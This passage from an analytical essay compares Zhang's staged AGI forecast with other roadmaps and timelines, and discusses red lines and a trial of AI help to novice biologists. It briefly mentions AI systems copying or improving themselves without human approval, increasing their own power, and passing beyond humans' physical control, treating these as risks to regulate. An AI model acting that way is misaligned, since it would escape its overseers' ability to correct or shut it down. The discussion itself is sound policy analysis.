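Zhang's proposals have changed less. In the 2024 text he asks companies, national foundations and research institutes to put more than 10% of their investment in large models into research on the risks. He wants every robot to have a legally responsible owner, whether a person or a company. This proposal also covers biological systems, where it is harder to apply. If a brain-controlled hand injures a bystander, the patient, the manufacturer and the software developer could all be responsible, and he doesn't say how to choose between them.

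He also wants red lines that forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, or to unduly increase their own power and influence. In the same text he lists agents that upgrade themselves as a direction in which AI will develop, so the effect of the first rule depends heavily on what counts as approval. His institute's spring text adds compulsory registration for systems above a certain level of capability. If a system crosses a red line, its operators must shut it down together with every copy. That may be possible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded. Zhang expects 80% of large models to have open weights.

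The red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Zhang took part in the first, in Britain in October 2023, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In March 2024 he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and about 30 others in Beijing, where the participants signed a statement that contains both of his red lines. The statement also has one against systems that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Zhang's text of June 2024 lists only the first two, followed by an ellipsis.

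### Biological misuse before biological intelligence

The red line on weapons matters most for biology. In his 2025 editorial, Zhang writes that the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields has already risen from "low" to "medium". He doesn't say whose scale this is. If he is right, the risk has reached that level about twenty years before his deadline for biological intelligence. A chatbot can cause harm without a robot or implant by explaining a laboratory procedure to a person who then carries it out.

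In practice, a novice with AI help may still fail at the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

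With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further in the other tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

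The models have improved since. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological security, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and reported that it scored higher than any model the group had tested before on three of four measures of biological knowledge (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). But models already did well on such measures in 2025, when they helped the novices so little. The trial also left out trained biologists, who have the manual skills and might gain more from a model's advice. For novices, at least, the obstacle seems to be the manual work, and a robot that could do it would make Zhang's ordering of the risks much more plausible.

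## How the forecast compares with other roadmaps to AGI

### What counts as a step

Most other roadmaps to AGI have no biological stage, and several have no physical one either. Zhang's stages apply the same standard, human-level ability, to different domains. Other roadmaps more often divide progress by ability, with each stage a more capable or more independent system.

The roadmap closest to Zhang's comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, told its June 2026 conference that BAAI wants AI, the physical world and the life sciences to interact, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). These are nearly Zhang's three domains, but BAAI works on them at the same time. The technology site Leiphone reported that BAAI presented two models at the conference, one that turns brain recordings from people,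 macaques and mice into tokens and another for drug discovery.

Huang's 2024 timetable for AGI leaves out biology. AI has weaker cognition than humans at Level 0, which he considers past, and stronger cognition at Level 1, which he thinks is happening now. At Level 2, around 2035, AI also surpasses humans in physical action, and humans can no longer physically control it. The next three levels, which have no dates, concern consciousness, self-awareness and an intelligence independent of human knowledge. Huang and Zhang give similar dates for machines with bodies, although Huang's milestone is more demanding.

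OpenAI's scale has five levels, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists from an internal document. AI at these levels can converse (chatbots), solve problems at human level (reasoners), take actions (agents), help with invention (innovators), and do the work of an organization (organizations). A system could reach all five levels as software alone. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on this scale, since OpenAI defines it separately as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, so meeting the definition may require robots.

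Zhang's stages do not include the step from chatbot to agent. His 2024 text lists "autonomous intelligence" among the five directions for large models, but his forecast leaves it out. The omission matters because the growing independence of AI systems is one of the largest changes since he wrote the text.

Google DeepMind's scheme, set out in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is the most exact. It rates a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. Zhang's threshold of 95% falls between "expert" and the next level, which starts at the 99th percentile. The scheme compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as fluent speakers of English for a written English task. Zhang's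 definition doesn't specify whether its comparison is limited in this way.

Morris and colleagues also say that a robot body makes a system more general, but that AGI doesn't require one. They grade autonomy separately, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits them with precision on this point.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system tasks it has not seen before, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what share of the adults the system outperforms. This is an easier comparison group than skilled adults, at least for specialist work. Burnell and colleagues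 acknowledge that good tests of learning, attention and social cognition are still scarce, so they cannot yet say how far away AGI is. But other researchers could build the test from their description, which they could not do with Zhang's new Turing test.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a three-stage roadmap ending in self-improving AI in a September 2025 keynote, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. In the first stage AI learns from people, and in the second it assists them by using tools and carrying out tasks. In the third it surpasses them because it can build its own training systems and redesign its own models. Wu placed the industry in the second stage and gave no date for the third. Alibaba sells the computing power this would need, which is a reason for some caution about how inevitable he makes it sound.

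### What drives the next step

In Zhang's account, the later stages depend on data, machines and new algorithms that are not yet available. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of the AI company Zhipu, also expects AI to master work inside computers before it enters the physical world, but for a different reason. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he argues that AI must learn to combine sight, sound and touch and to complete long tasks before it can have a useful body.

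Huang believes the method already exists. He thinks next-token prediction, which is used to train language models, will work equally well for images, robot movements and measurements of molecules. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says BAAI adapted its Emu3 model to control robots and that it matched models designed for robotics on a standard test of long tasks. He argues that scaling is not near its end, because only language data are running out.

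The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate AI research first. In its model, AI starts by automating coding, then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, and after that improves itself much faster than people could improve it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define the coding milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

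The group's main evidence is a speed-up that may already be under way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, AI alone accounts for a factor of

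2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is the figure the forecasters use. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation then gives 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would be a useful tool and the high end something close to a new industrial process, so a great deal depends on a rough estimate for one company.

### Would automated research shorten the later stages?

Zhang's reasoning gives some support to the AI Futures Project's forecast. He says digital intelligence has progressed fast because data is plentiful and results come quickly and can be checked. AI research has both advantages, so it should be among the first professions that AI takes over. AI could then develop the new algorithms he is waiting for.

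Better algorithms would help robots directly. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot thinks a general household robot needs about 100 million hours of training data. If the hundredfold efficiency gain Zhang wants also applied to data, one million hours would be enough. A fleet of 500 robots could collect that in a year if each recorded 2,000 hours.

Someone would still have to build the robots. Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, considers this problem in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI begins by directing human workers, who already have good hands and need only instructions, and Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then build more robots and factories, and at first their number might double about once a year. At that rate the 5 million industrial robots of 2025 would outnumber 8.9 billion people after

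log₂(8,900 / 5) ≈ 10.8 years

Zhang also expects robots to outnumber people in about ten years. That would require something like Forethought's industrial explosion to begin almost immediately, but he describes no mechanism that could cause one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the corresponding argument for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. He predicts that it would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. If he is right, the biological stage can follow the information stage directly, with robots as one tool among several.

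The usual reply is that cells still take days to grow and factories take years to build, however clever their designers are. Amodei accepts much of this, which is why he predicts a tenfold acceleration instead of a thousandfold one. AI research faces similar delays, since automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments.

A simple calculation shows how much the delays matter. Suppose that AI makes all thinking and design ten times faster from the start of 2028, but has no effect on waiting. If T is the time that the work would otherwise take and w is the share of it spent waiting, the new time is

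t = T × (w + (1 − w) / 10)

Zhang's deadline for biological intelligence is mid-2044, 16.5 years after the start of 2028. Suppose thinking becomes ten times faster from 2028 but waiting takes as long as before. If waiting makes up 20% of the 16.5 years, the work would take 4.6 years and end in 2032. At 50%, it would take 9.1 years and end in early 2037. At 80%, it would take 13.5 years and end in mid-2041, only three years before Zhang's deadline.

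Nobody knows the share for biology as a whole, and AI could also reduce it. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials recruit faster, but their results still take a long time. The case for a shorter timetable is therefore much stronger for drug design than for testing.

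Wu's roadmap offers a different objection to the AI Futures Project. He thinks AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code because everything it needs to learn about them is available as text. In other fields it has mostly second-hand summaries written by people, and it needs raw data from the physical world to surpass those people. If so, robots and sensors would have to spread before AI could improve itself very far, and Zhang's physical stage would come before the explosion in research. METR's estimated speed-up is some evidence against this, at least for AI research, which is largely mathematics and code.

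Politics could also slow the process, though Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zhang's red line against unapproved self-improvement might not delay it, because a company in a hurry could approve every round.

### How far apart the dates are

The table sets the roadmaps side by side. Three of them, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Forethought, describe steps without committing to a year.

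| Roadmap | What counts as a step | What drives the next step | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A new domain: information, physical, biological | Data, machines and new algorithms | 2029, 2034 and 2044; AGI 2039–2044 |
| Huang, BAAI | Superhuman cognition, then bodies, then consciousness | Next-token prediction on physical and scientific data | Superhuman robots in about 2035 |
| OpenAI | More independent work, from chatbot to organization | Not specified | None |
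| Google DeepMind | A higher percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks | Not specified | None |
| Wu, Alibaba | Learning from people, assisting them, surpassing them | Raw physical data and self-learning | Second stage in 2025; none for the third |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of coding, then of research | AI that does AI research | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Forethought | AI-directed human labour, then robots that build robots | Automated thinking, then automated production | None |
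| Amodei | General digital AI, then rapid progress in science | Millions of AI experts | AI possibly from 2026; a century of biology 5–10 years later |

Individual forecasts are often much earlier than Zhang's 2039 to 2044. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of both its papers on AGI, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (November 2026). The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that his fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. The members of the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

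Much of this gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues credit Legg with the idea of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Hassabis also means the full range of human cognitive abilities. Zhang's AGI must master physical tasks as well, and he expects it to take as long as biological intelligence. This may be because he predicted in 2024 that information, physical and biological intelligence would eventually merge. He expects information intelligence alone by about 2029, close to the dates Legg and Hassabis give for AGI.

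In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who is sceptical of short timelines, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That date is much closer to Zhang's date for AGI than to Legg's, and so is the milestone itself if full automation includes manual work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, a possibility that Zhang's range leaves out.

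Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since human-level performance in Zhang's information stage is a weaker claim than beating top scientists at research. The larger disagreement is about how quickly the later stages follow. Zhang allows another five years for robots and fifteen for biology after 2029, which seems to assume that AI researchers will keep working at their present speed. Anyone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 should expect both stages to arrive sooner.

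The use of the term "AGI" can also change without any change in the technology. In September 2025, Wu called AGI a goal that "now appears inevitable". By November he was describing it as a present reality, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), a report on the news site TMTPost. Zhang's forecast is more specific because it gives a percentage. Translation adds to the confusion, since Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, without implying that it resembles human cognition, according to a translator's note to *Song-Chun Zhu*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

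His dates are also unusually steady. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI take over coding in early 2027. By the end of that year Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had a median forecast of late 2029 for a similar milestone, and in April 2026 he moved it up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the whole group expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. These shifts are a reason not to rely heavily on the latest forecast. But the group publishes its reasons and revises its forecasts when the evidence changes, while Zhang kept to 15 to 20 years.

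### Song-Chun Zhu's objection

Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that larger language models will not lead to AGI. He has worked on learning from data himself, and built an early large collection of labelled images in 2005, according to *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which his institute published. In a July 2026 speech, he argued that intelligence comes from an internal system of values that makes an agent explore and create, and that passively fitting outside data cannot produce it.

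He and his colleagues set out the technical case in *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to test for AGI. They imagine a household robot that has been given no instructions and finds a baby crying on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee. The robot needs values to decide what matters and an understanding of cause and effect to find an action that works. They argue that a language model has no values that would lead it to set its own tasks, and that it learns how people describe causes without testing those causes itself.

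Their proposed test takes place in a simulated world. They define a task as a pair

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

where each φ is a set of situations that count as the same for the purpose. For tidying a table, φ_initial contains every untidy arrangement and φ_target every tidy one. A computer can generate endless tasks in this way, so a developer cannot train a system on all of them in advance.

Peng and colleagues also argue that no fixed number of tasks makes a system general, because if N tasks are too few, so are N + 1. As a proof, this is no better than the old argument that no number of grains makes a heap. But it still raises a problem for Zhang, because if the number of possible tasks is unlimited, "95% of tasks" has no meaning until somebody decides which tasks to count and how much weight to give each one.

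Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. It describes language models as confined to language, but their successors now work with images and control robots. They have also gone much further in mathematics and protein design than a sceptic would have expected in 2024. Zhu's own alternative is far less proven. In an interview in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he calls Tongtong the first AGI agent. Tongtong is a simulated child who began with toys in one small room and now handles errands in a virtual town. Zhu also accuses companies of using "AGI" to raise money, though his own use of the label for Tongtong seems just as generous.

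Zhang agrees with part of the objection. In his 2024 text, he criticizes current algorithms for using far more energy than the brain, and calls for world models, a form of memory modelled on DNA, and systems that combine probability with fixed rules. Zhu likewise wants new algorithms, models of human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. But Zhang expects large models to remain the main technical route for ten years, and would keep the general approach while replacing the mechanisms inside them.

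Zhang disagrees with Huang more sharply than with Zhu about the underlying algorithms. Huang considers next-token prediction with Transformers the path to AGI, while Zhang thinks new technology may replace both. Nothing has replaced them so far, which favours Huang. If the two together also solve robotics, Zhang will have been wrong about the algorithms, and physical intelligence could arrive earlier than he forecasts.
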